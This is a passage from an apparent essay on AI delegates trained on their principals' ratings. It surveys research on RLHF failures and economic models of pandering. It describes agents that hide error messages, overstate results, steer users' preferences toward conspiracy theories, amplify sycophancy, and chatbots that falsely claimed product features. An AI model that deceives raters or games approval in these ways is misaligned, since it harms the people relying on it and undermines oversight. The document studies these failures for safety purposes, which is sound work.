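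Timing matters too. Liang, Hu and colleagues prove that waiting brings a rater's comparisons closer to those of someone who could see all the consequences. After N periods, the value she has not yet seen can distort a comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst utility possible in one period. With γ = 0.9 per month and monthly utility between −1 and 1, the limit is 18 for a rating given at once, about 5 after a year and 1.4 after two. The proof assumes that she sees what has happened so far and judges it consistently, apart from random error. Waiting two years to correct a delegate would be safer for the ratings and worse for nearly everything else, since the agent would go on making the same mistake in the meantime.

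### Ratings that rest on a partial view

Even after a decision's results are in, the principal may see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software and a person who judges its work from a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the person can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors.

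Their general model gives each course of events a true value, G, and an apparent value, G_obs, which is what the person would expect the value to be after seeing only her observations. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she sees everything, so with unlimited data it trains the agent to maximise apparent value. For any way of behaving,

average apparent value = average true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

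If one agent looks best to the person and a different agent is best, with no ties on either measure, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. The person must therefore overestimate the first agent more than the second, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation deceptive inflation and the reduced underestimation overjustification. They prove that at least one must occur, provided that the same events always produce the same observations.

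Deceptive inflation in a delegate would look like the report that omits last year's overspending. Overjustification is less obvious, because the agent gives the principal true information but gives up more to provide it than the information is worth. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on what he did last week, leaving his supervisor no time to discuss what he should do next. A delegate might turn down a good contract because its merits take ten pages to explain, and sign a worse one that looks good in a two-line summary.

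The fault depends partly on how much the principal trusts the agent. In the first example, a trusting person encourages concealment. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, and a suspicious person takes the lack of an entry to mean that the agent skipped the job. The agent then learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues give another case in which the agent hides bad luck and accepts a loss to reveal good luck. A delegate with that habit would write at length about the funded projects that did well.

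If the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, she would discount every favorable report by the right amount, and the gap between apparent and true value would disappear. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic, and a principal who delegates to save time seems especially unlikely to be one.

Their model also leaves out the agent's own reports to the person, which are central to delegates. It assumes that her observations depend only on the state of the world, not directly on what the agent does. They mention the omitted case, with the example of a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing. The subtraction above does not depend on where the person's observations come from, so the same two faults should appear in a delegate that writes its own reports and maximises how good its decisions look. Such a delegate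 can also mislead her more easily, since writing a false sentence takes less effort than tampering with a log.

### Preferences that the agent can change

The arguments so far assume that the principal's preferences stay fixed while her beliefs change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person's frame of mind determines how she scores each action, and the agent's actions can change that frame of mind.

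Their main example concerns Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob now would give the first one a score of −100, but seeing it would make him a believer who gives each further one +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them gets a higher total by converting him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Bob would never want this before his conversion but always would afterwards, so no single course of action is best by both standards.

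The grants-or-thrift example contains a milder version, because principals who favour thrift approve of the agent's votes with probability 0.9, against 0.8 for those who favour grants. Suppose a single vote against a grant, accompanied by a stern essay on waste, would convert a principal from favouring grants to favouring thrift. She approves of that vote with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the agent loses 0.4 expected approvals on it and gains 0.1 on every later vote. The agent breaks even after four more votes, and over 29 votes including the first, the House of Stake maximum, it gains a net 2.4 expected approvals.

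An agent that planned only one vote ahead would leave her alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person who has two possible frames of mind and cannot reverse a change from one to the other. If the best long-run average score after the change exceeds the best without it, an agent that looks far enough ahead will bring the change about. Planning less far ahead does not solve the problem, however, because a recommender system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait. It would have to look further ahead to detect the loss of trust that follows. A flattering report could likewise earn a high rating now and lose trust later.

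Part of the difficulty is deciding whose judgement should count when a person's judgement changes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find faults in all of them. Four of them correspond to ways in which someone might run a delegate:

| Whose judgement counts | How a delegate might use it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | She rates every vote as it happens | It can pay to make her easier to please |
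| Hers at the end | She reviews the whole year in December | Any change that ends in approval pays, whatever she thought before |
| Hers at the start | The agent follows a profile from the first day | The agent may resist or undo a sincere change of mind |
| An ideal one | The agent aims at what she would choose after study | Someone has to decide which judgement is ideal |

Carroll and colleagues see standard RLHF as closest to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading all of it. They describe this objective as "carte blanche" for influence. Post-decision feedback works the same way, since the principal rates a vote after the agent has explained it to her. Representing, as defined earlier, belongs in the fourth row, so choosing it as the objective is a choice about values, which ratings cannot settle.

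Influence can be good. A delegate whose reports taught its principal how treasuries work would also change her ratings, and she might be grateful. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe both good and bad influence, so the formal model alone cannot identify which has occurred. They suggest permitting only behaviour that the person would prefer to having no system at all, in every frame of mind she might reach. In Bob's case, that leaves doing nothing as the only option. A delegate under this rule might be unable to explain its votes, because doing so could change its principal's opinions, and that would be a serious loss.

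### When training amplifies a bias in the ratings

A small preference for agreeable answers can become a large one in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts that reveal a mistaken belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. In the idealised form of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

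new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. The share of agreeing answers then rises exactly when agreement correlates with e^(β × reward) among the answers the starting model gives. For weak training the condition becomes simpler: agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 62% of the time. If answers within each type are equally appealing, the reward model will score agreement about half a point higher than correction. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 41% of the time. With β = 4, it agrees 76% of the time, considerably more often than the raters chose agreement.

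Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic to trace the reward back to the raters. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer, they compute the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average these log-odds. If the reward model's formula fits the raters' preferences, the reward favours agreement exactly when the average is positive. If it fits badly, the average has to exceed a margin that grows with the misfit.

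Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when training would make agreement less common. If they win 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd, they win 54% of comparisons overall. Yet their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so weak training would reduce agreement. Strong training can still increase it if a few agreeing answers score exceptionally well.

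The condition does not always hold. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt, and the agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. Training on human judgements therefore often amplifies sycophancy, but not always. The experiment also matters for delegates that never retrain a network, because drafting several reports and sending the one with the highest predicted rating is the same kind of selection.

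Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters may favour answers that agree with a mistaken prompt because they share the mistake. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and weaker when somebody else does. They have not tested this. In post-decision feedback, the principal always rates a delegate that is responding to her own views, so the bias would be stronger. Having her do the rating means that nobody has to guess what she wanted, which is the best argument for the method, but it may also leave her uncorrected when she is wrong, as she was about the workshop budget.

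Pooling ratings from many principals would help with mistakes that differ from person to person. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, and checking whether raters agree with one another will not remove it. This applies to members who all read reports in the same persuasive style.

The theory is a limited guide to delegates because it assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and defines sycophancy as agreement with something false. A preference for software over events is neither true nor false, so the theory applies more clearly to a delegate's claims about the facts of a case than to its votes.

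### Optimising a rating too hard

Pleasing is one form of overoptimisation, in which a proxy score keeps rising while true quality levels off and may then fall. The proxy here is a reward model, or any other prediction of ratings, which stands in for what people want. An agent that searches for high proxy scores will find better decisions at first, but as the search continues, it increasingly finds decisions whose scores are too high. Overoptimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

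Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023 with a large reward model standing in for human judges. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recount, true reward at first rose with the square root of the distance that training had moved the model from its starting point, and past a certain distance it declined. Aouad and colleagues ask how that distance should depend on the amount of data. In a simplified model they prove a ceiling:

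gain in true reward ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here s is the standard deviation of true quality among the possible answers, K is the distance moved, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that suit a given prompt. When p is low, little of what the raters compared is useful for the next case. The formula shows that data and optimisation limit each other and the value of extra data grows extremely slowly.

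With p = 0.1, 29 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.0 standard deviations, and 200,000 allow at most 4.6. Aouad and colleagues recommend moving a distance of roughly log(pM). Picking the best of N drafts moves at most log N, so a delegate with 29 comparisons should choose among about three drafts, while a developer with 200,000 could choose among about 20,000. The recommendation holds for large numbers of comparisons, so the figure of three is only a rough guide. Aouad and colleagues checked their law on up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. The law also assumes that raters' errors are random, so comparisons that the agent has influenced would support less optimisation.

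*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that the harm from overoptimisation depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. If very large errors are rare compared with very large true gains, optimising the proxy remains useful. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

A yes-or-no vote looks unfavourable by this test. The vote can only be right or wrong, but a report's persuasiveness has no obvious limit. An agent might draft many pairs of a vote and a report, then send the pair with the highest predicted rating. Once it has drafted pairs with both votes, nearly all further improvement in the predicted rating comes from the reports. If a few reports are vastly more persuasive than the rest and are equally likely to accompany either vote, the agent's vote gets closer to a coin toss as it considers more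 drafts. If persuasion is easier when the vote confirms what the principal already thought, the vote would be worse than a coin toss whenever she was mistaken.

Choosing a different training method is not enough to avoid this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation in RLHF, in methods without a separate reward model and in systems that only select among finished answers. Developers also can't rely on the proxy's own scores to detect the problem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that a reward model trained on data with half the labels swapped gave steadily rising scores while its selections were no better than random.

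### Does treating ratings as evidence solve the problem?

The main reply to these arguments is that they apply to agents that maximise ratings, whereas an agent that treats ratings only as evidence has no reason to flatter. The grants-or-thrift example supports this reply as long as the agent's rating model is correct. If the agent knows how a persuasive report affects approval, its belief moves from 0.50 to 0.53 after an approval and to 0.33 after a disapproval. With an 85% chance of approval, the expected belief is 0.85 × 0.53 + 0.15 × 0.33 = 0.50, so flattery cannot shift the belief on average.

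An agent that aims to decide well later even has a reason to write plain reports, because they get more informative ratings. One rating of a plainly reported vote raises its chance of matching the principal on the next such case to 75%, compared with only 55% when the report is persuasive, because almost everybody approves of a persuasively reported vote.

With the old rating model, the calculation changes to 0.85 × 0.73 + 0.15 × 0.22, or 0.65. The persuasive style now shifts the agent's belief towards grants before any rating has arrived. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent's own actions can shift what it expects to learn about its goal. Its example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. Banking is the easier career to succeed in. If both parents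 would give the same answer, the child learns something by asking either one. But if the mother would always say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child decides the career by choosing whom to ask, and a child who wants an easy success asks the mother.

Whether a delegate would exploit a wrong rating model depends on how well it can predict the effect of its reports on ratings. An agent that believes its wording doesn't affect ratings has no reason to write persuasively, though its beliefs will go wrong if it happens to do so. An agent is more worrying if it can predict how a report will affect approval but still uses the wrong model to update its beliefs. If one type of principal is easier to serve, this agent gains by steering its own beliefs towards that type. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent with a riggable learning process may even accept a sure loss, by the standard of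 every goal it is considering, to influence which goal it ends up with.

A steady average does not rule out all manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent's goal is for White or for Black to win a game of chess, and the agent will play that side. Before the toss, it can swap the goals without swapping the sides. Each goal has a one-half chance either way, but the agent prefers to swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, which they call "uninfluenceable". The goal must depend only on facts about the world that the agent's actions cannot change, so that learning the goal means discovering those facts. A principal's settled values might meet this condition, but opinions she forms while reading the agent's reports would not.

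The reply therefore holds only if the agent has a correct rating model, which it cannot learn from ratings alone. In the example, a principal who favours grants approves of 80% of plainly reported grant votes, and a principal who favours thrift approves of 80% of persuasively reported ones. If the agent doesn't know how persuasive its reports are, it cannot tell these two principals apart, however many ratings they give. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work that concluded more generally that, without further assumptions, a system cannot learn both a person's values and her way of expressing them from her behaviour. The agent needs information from outside the feedback loop, such as a vote that the principal casts before she reads its report.

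Even a correct model of how the rater gives ratings may not be enough. Lang and colleagues examine what an agent could learn if it knew exactly how the rater forms beliefs from what she sees. Her feedback sometimes determines her preferences completely, but in other cases different preferences would produce the same feedback. For instance, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the agent cannot learn from her ratings how much she minds the suppression. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, and in the fourth it still learned to hide errors. They also prove that where the feedback does determine her preferences, a small error in the assumed rating model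 causes only a small error in what the agent infers.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant can have an incentive to interfere with what the principal sees even in an assistance game, where it shares her goal. For example, if she always picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant can hide some information to learn her preferences from what she chooses. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly, which a delegate could allow by accepting written comments. The assistant has another incentive to interfere when she decides irrationally, because it may then get her a better result by controlling what she knows.

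A delegate may not fit either description exactly. It might store ratings as evidence in a text profile but write its reports with a language model that may already have been trained with RLHF on what pleases readers. The profile then gives the agent no reason to flatter, but the language model may still write flattering reports, and the ratings of those reports will overstate how well the agent understands its principal.

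## What economic models say about agents judged by approval

Employers and voters also have to judge agents whose work they cannot fully check, and economists have modelled how those agents respond. The persuasive delegate raised its ratings mainly by changing its reports, but in most of the economic models the agent changes its decision, even though the principal reasons perfectly and does not like being flattered.

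### Paying for agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies firms that judge a worker by a supervisor's opinion because they have no objective measure of his output. The worker's job is to find something out, such as what a project will cost. The supervisor already has a rough impression of the answer, and the worker has some idea of what it is. To motivate him, the firm pays him more when his report agrees with her impression, since a worker who has investigated will usually come closer to it than one who has made up a number. But this also gives him a reason to shade his report towards what he thinks she believes.

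Suppose an employee estimates a cost at $100,000 and has heard that his supervisor expects about $140,000. Suppose also that his estimate, her impression and the rumour about her impression each add an independent error of the same typical size. Her impression is some evidence about the cost, so his best estimate of the cost moves a third of the way towards the rumoured figure, to about $113,000. If the firm pays him for closeness to her impression, he instead reports his best guess of that impression, which is two-thirds of the way to the rumoured figure, at about $127,000. About half of this increase over his original estimate comes from learning from his supervisor, and the rest comes from trying to please her.

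If the worker had heard nothing about his supervisor's view, his best guess of it would have been his own estimate, and he would have reported $100,000 honestly. The better he can guess what she thinks, the more he shades his report toward her view. This is a problem for an AI delegate because its preference model is meant to predict its principal. If the model learns the principal's first impressions of proposals as well as her aims, the agent can use it to shade its reports toward those impressions.

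The firm may do better by giving up incentive pay. Pay that does not depend on the report produces the least effort but complete honesty, as Prat (2005) summarises the trade-off in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*. Prendergast also finds that the desire to conform is likely to make firms centralise decisions, presumably because a supervisor loses little by deciding alone if her staff mostly repeat her views.

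### When the principal's first view is wrong

With a yes-or-no vote, the accuracy lost by conforming is easy to calculate. Suppose the principal's first view of a proposal is right 60% of the time and the agent's analysis is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The agent is right and she is wrong on 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of proposals, and the reverse happens on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. They therefore disagree on 44% of proposals, and the agent is right in 0.32 / 0.44, or 73%, of those cases.

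| | Agent gives way to her first view | Agent follows its analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 60% | 80% |
| Approval if she rates at once, by her own view | 100% | 56% |
| Approval if she rates after learning which vote was right | 60% | 80% |

If the user rates the agent immediately, an agent that defers to her gets approval every time, even though it is wrong in 73% of their disagreements. The agent is rewarded for following its analysis when she rates it after learning the outcome.

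Real principals would often fall in between. Suppose the principal learns which vote was right with probability q before she rates, and otherwise rates by her first view. When the analysis disagrees with that view, following the analysis earns approval with probability 0.73q, and deferring to her earns it with probability (1 − q) + 0.27q. Following the analysis earns approval more often only if q is above about 69%. A principal who seldom hears how a project turned out could easily have a lower q.

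If she knew these percentages, she should change her mind whenever the agent disagreed with her. She would then stop penalizing disagreement, but her ratings would also no longer show whether the agent had done the analysis or tossed a coin, because she would approve either way.

Some voters do seem to defer in this way. *Political Machinations* (Chipman, 2016) describes an experiment by David Broockman and Daniel Butler in which eight state legislators wrote to constituents about their positions. Voters who learned that their legislator held a position they opposed did not approve of the legislator any less, and they became more likely to adopt the position. Adding arguments to the letter made no difference. Broockman suggests that people may trust their representatives or not care much about the issues. A principal who had chosen her own delegate might trust it even more. Her immediate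 ratings would then put less pressure on the delegate to give way, but would reveal little about its judgement.

Agents can also avoid choosing between their own analysis and approval by explaining the same vote differently to different people. In a 2007 experiment that Chipman describes, US senators answered letters from both sides of the immigration debate. They were open about their votes, but might mention an amendment for more green cards to one constituent and an amendment for border security to another. The tailored letters raised support among constituents who disagreed with the senator, and misled some of them into thinking the senator agreed with them.

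### Pandering to voters

Politicians face the problem in the table at every election. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled a leader who must choose between a popular policy and an unpopular one that she believes is better. According to Chipman, Shotts expects a newly elected leader to choose the better policy, because voters have time to see it work. As the election approaches, voters become less likely to see the results before they vote, so she has more reason to pander. Pandering should also be worst in close races, since a leader who is far ahead can choose an unpopular policy and still win.

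Stanford GSB (2011), the business school where Shotts teaches, calls the cause an "asymmetric burden of proof". Voters who never learn the outcome assume the popular policy was right, so only the unpopular one needs results to vindicate it. A delegate whose principal rates each vote the next day is always in the position of a politician in the last week before an election, judged before the results are known.

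Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask when voters would do better with "judges", officials who never face re-election. Their model has two successive decisions, and each time the popular option is right with probability p. The official knows which option is right. With probability π she shares the voters' aims, and otherwise she wants the opposite. The ratio δ measures how much she values a second term compared with getting her own way in the first.

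If voters cannot learn whether the first decision was right before they vote again, and δ is above 1, every official does the popular thing. With p = 0.6 and π = 0.8, the expected number of right decisions out of two is

- 2p = 1.2 if the voters decide for themselves,
- p + π = 1.4 if they elect a politician,
- 2π = 1.6 if they appoint a judge.

Here the politician does what the voters want the first time and acts like a judge the second time, so one of the other arrangements could do better than elections.

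This result changes if voters may learn before the election whether the first decision was right. Let q be the probability that they do. If δq is above 1, the official makes the right first decision even when she privately wants the opposite, and the expected total rises to 1 + π = 1.8. When a second term is worth twice as much to her as getting her way (δ = 2), q must be above one half for this to happen, while universal pandering remains possible only if q is below one quarter. The desire for approval can therefore lead even an official with the wrong aims to decide correctly, provided results arrive quickly enough.

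The desire for approval also affects what officials try to find out. Maskin and Tirole show that politicians are less willing than judges to pay for expert knowledge, because it is worth less to someone who could lose her job by acting on it. Politicians would rather pay for opinion polls. Likewise, a delegate trained on immediate ratings may gain more from predicting what its principal will think of the word "workshops" than from reading page nine of the budget.

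There is some evidence that real officials respond to elections. Maskin and Tirole cite Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, who found that people file more employment-discrimination charges in American states where judges face re-election. Besley and Payne attribute the difference to the judges' incentives rather than to the kind of person who becomes a judge. The difference in charges suggests that elected judges decide cases differently, but it does not show whether they decide them worse.

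When many members rate a delegate together, as in the NEAR Foundation's final plan, the delegate may favor the majority at the minority's expense. Suppose siding with the majority gains the group 1 unit in 70% of cases, but in the other 30% it hurts the minority so badly that the group loses a net 3 units. Always siding with the majority then averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 per decision, while an official who did so only when it helped the group would average 0.7. In the model, even an official who weighs both interests sides with the majority every time if she wants re-election badly enough and voters get no feedback.

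An adviser who shares nearly all of the principal's preferences can still have an incentive to recommend what she will approve. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, model an adviser who agrees with his principal about the projects but gives no weight to what she could gain by choosing none of them. If choosing none is moderately attractive to her, he recommends a project that looks better, even when both of them would be better off with another one, because he worries that she will turn down the less impressive project and fund nothing.

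Some economists are more optimistic about approval. *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024) quotes Wittman's 1989 argument that political competition rewards politicians who win office by informing voters. But this works because a challenger can tell voters that the incumbent's popular policy was a mistake, and a delegate normally has no challenger. In the 60/80 example, an agent that overrides its principal and explains itself perfectly can earn at most 100% approval, which it would also have earned by deferring to the principal.

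### Seeing the vote before the result

Prat shows that a principal benefits from seeing the results of her agent's decisions but can be harmed by seeing the agent's actions. His example uses abstract signals, but it can be recast as an analyst who checks proposals for hidden faults and then votes on them. Half of the proposals are faulty, and half of all analysts are able. An able analyst finds every fault but also raises a false alarm on half of the sound proposals. A poor analyst's findings are coin tosses. The analyst does not know which kind he is and cares only about whether the principal thinks he is able.

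Suppose she sees how he voted and later learns whether the proposal was faulty. If he always voted as he found, she would put the chance that he is able at

- 2/3 if he rejected a faulty proposal,
- 1/2 if he rejected a sound one,
- 1/2 if he supported a sound one,
- 0 if he supported a faulty one.

Rejecting a proposal never makes the agent look worse than supporting it, and sometimes makes him look better. He therefore rejects every proposal, which is right only half the time and reveals nothing about his ability.

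If she instead learns only whether his vote was right, a right vote raises her estimate of his ability to 3/5 and a wrong one lowers it to 2/5. He then does best by voting according to what he found, and he is right 5/8 of the time. She gets better decisions and learns more about him than if she saw how he voted.

The harm arises because one vote is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able analysts raised false alarms on no more than a quarter of sound proposals, analysts would still vote honestly when the principal watched the votes, and watching would help her tell able analysts from poor ones. Prat also finds that the more reliably a principal sees consequences, the more of the actions she can see without harm. He concludes that she should not see an action before its consequences. In post-decision feedback, she usually sees the action first.

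Prat cites research by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues on American investment funds as a possible real-world example. Pension funds, whose managers explain their strategies directly to clients, underperformed mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at annual returns. The result fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

### How much an agent should defer

In the 60/80 example, the principal and the agent disagree about how to serve her aims, such as whether a team will deliver the software she wants. The example assumes this question has a right answer by her own standards. If they disagree about whether software matters more than events, the decision is hers, and an agent that overrides her is wrong.

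In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) separate an agent's accuracy from its values. They show that a principal who delegates every kind of decision to an agent needs it to share her values almost perfectly. For a particular kind of decision, better knowledge can make up for some difference in values, as it does when people rely on a doctor or a financial adviser. Suppose the agent is accurate 80% of the time and the principal 60%. If the agent shares her aims on a fraction v of questions and has the opposite aims on the rest, it gives her the right answer with probability 0.8v + 0.2(1 − v), which beats her own 60% only if v is above two-thirds. The agent can't tell from a low rating alone whether she disputes its facts or its aims.

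Political thinkers have long disagreed about how closely representatives should follow their constituents' views. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". *Training AI to Govern for Us*, an account of a Stanford class in which students built AI agents to vote for them, applies Burke's words to these agents. Most people have no settled view on most issues, so an agent has to interpret their values without quietly substituting its own. Maskin and Tirole side with George Clymer, a delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, who wanted representatives to "think for and not with" their constituents. They add that voters commonly gave their representatives instructions in the eighteenth century.

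The political theorist Hanna Pitkin took a position between these in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She argued that representing people means acting in their interest while remaining responsive to them. A representative may go against their wishes, but should not do so persistently, and should be able to explain why doing so was in their interest.

By Pitkin's standard, a delegate is pleasing its principal when it gives way to her opinion for the sake of the rating, despite having good reason to think she would vote differently after studying the case. But a delegate can have other reasons to give way. The principal's opinion may contain information the delegate lacks, as the supervisor's did in the cost example. She may also want some decisions to go her way even at the risk of a mistake, because the vote is hers.

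### Training in place of incentives

The agents in these models conform because they want pay, office or a reputation. An AI delegate has no salary or career. In the Stanford class, agents received tokens they could use to buy one another's votes, but *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that they did not really care about their balances, because the tokens weren't connected to anything real. Telling a delegate that it will lose its position if its ratings are poor might have just as little effect.

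For an AI agent, training takes the place of these incentives. A politician panders because she can foresee how voters will react, but training on ratings can make an agent give way to its principal without foreseeing her reaction. In the 60/80 example, an agent that votes 29 times will disagree with its principal about 13 times, and only the ratings from those disagreements favour giving way over following its analysis. Even that few ratings could lead a language model to add "trust her first impression" to a text profile.

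Because of this difference, some of the economists' remedies have fewer drawbacks for delegates. A firm that stops paying for agreement gets less effort from its workers, but a delegate can read the whole budget whether or not anyone rewards it. If its principal stopped rewarding agreement, she would mainly lose what her ratings reveal about her aims. She also doesn't have to avoid seeing the votes, as Prat's principal does. A human agent cares what she thinks as soon as she sees his vote, but a delegate that learns only from ratings is unaffected until the software records a rating. She could read each vote the same day and wait for the results before rating it, though she would then be open to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it happened to turn out.

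Training can also make conformity last longer than elections do. In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials stop pandering in their final term because they no longer face an election. A delegate that has learned to conform will keep doing so after the ratings stop, until someone retrains it or edits its profile.

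## Experiments that train models on ratings and measure the result

To test whether training on ratings leads a language model to please people, researchers train it on its raters' approval and then score it on something the raters could not see, such as whether a television had the feature the model claimed. In the main experiments, the models advised shoppers, answered questions, wrote programs or booked flights, and language models played many of the users. None of these experiments involved delegates.

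### A shop with hidden product features

Liang and colleagues, who introduced RLHS, the method of showing raters an outcome before they rate, also tested the effect of collecting ratings before the outcome is known. They built a simulated shop in which a chatbot's advice could raise a customer's expectations without leading her to a better purchase. For example, the customer wants a television, and the shop has three, each with a price and eight other features, such as resolution and screen size. The chatbot can read the full list of features, but the customer has to ask about them. She has one feature she must have, perhaps 8K resolution, and in some scenarios she also wants the lowest price. The list leaves some features unspecified, so an honest chatbot sometimes has to say it doesn't know.

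The training data came from a repeated routine:

1. A language model playing the customer tells the chatbot what she needs and reads its advice.
2. She buys one of the three products or leaves without buying.
3. A simulation shows her the outcome. With "partial hindsight" she learns about the product she bought, and with "oracle hindsight" she gets the complete information. Ordinary RLHF skips this step.
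4. She compares the visit with a visit to another shop and picks the more satisfactory one.
5. Training shifts the chatbot towards the kind of advice she preferred.

The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes.

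Liang and colleagues then scored each visit by its true utility, U:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing,
- U = −1 if she buys a product that does not meet her requirement,
- U = (lowest price of any suitable product) / (price she paid) if it does.

In one test, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,860 and $1,438. A third cost $1,010, but the list did not give its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the cheapest one had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 set, for a utility of 1. The $1,860 set would have given her a utility of 0.77.

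As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended with an average rating of about 4.9 out of 5 and an average utility of −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of customers must have bought a product that did not meet their requirement, which was worse for them than leaving the shop. The rating scale listed accurate information as part of a five-star visit, but customers could not check this, and most gave five stars.

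With partial hindsight, the same model ended with a rating of about 3.8 and a utility of 0.18. For restaurant and course recommendations, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility.

The harm also depended on how the team used the comparisons. The figures above come from training the chatbot against a reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), as InstructGPT's developers did. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, utility was −0.51 under immediate feedback. The difference fits the theory of overoptimisation, because PPO lets the chatbot keep searching for answers that score well.

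Simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate to help. Utility still reached 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself instead of relying on the much larger model. This supports the argument that errors in the simulation do limited harm as long as the chatbot's advice cannot influence them.

Training on immediate ratings also affected performance on tasks unrelated to the shop. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise invented content, Llama-3-8B's accuracy in question answering fell from 57% to 50% after this training, but was 58% after hindsight training. Training a delegate's weights on ratings of grant votes might make it less reliable on other subjects. The risk is smaller if the ratings update a text profile instead, because the underlying model stays the same.

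A chatbot trained with partial hindsight could still mislead a customer without her finding out. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable ones at $950 and $770. The chatbot told her that only the $950 model qualified, and she bought it, for a utility of 0.81. She learned nothing about the cheaper machine from the simulated outcome, so she had no reason to complain. A principal would be in the same position if her delegate funded a decent project and passed over a better one.

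A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), used the same shop setting and compared the chatbot's claims about a feature with the truth. It found that RLHF can make assistants more prone to "bullshit", meaning statements made without regard for whether they are true.

### Two hundred real shoppers

Liang and colleagues also tested their chatbots on 200 people recruited online, assigning 20 to each of ten shopping scenarios. Half consulted a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half consulted one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature they needed and about the price, and then bought something or left. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the regret rate is the share who returned it.

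| | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are practically the same. With about 100 people in each group, a gap of 0.05 is only about a third of its standard error. Yet one chatbot left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, and the other clearly helped them. A principal who chose between two delegates by their immediate ratings could likewise have no reason to prefer the honest one.

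Ratings of individual visits were no more useful for the first chatbot. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between its users' immediate ratings and the utility they got, so software would have had little to learn from those ratings. Among people who used the hindsight-trained model, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to get higher utility.

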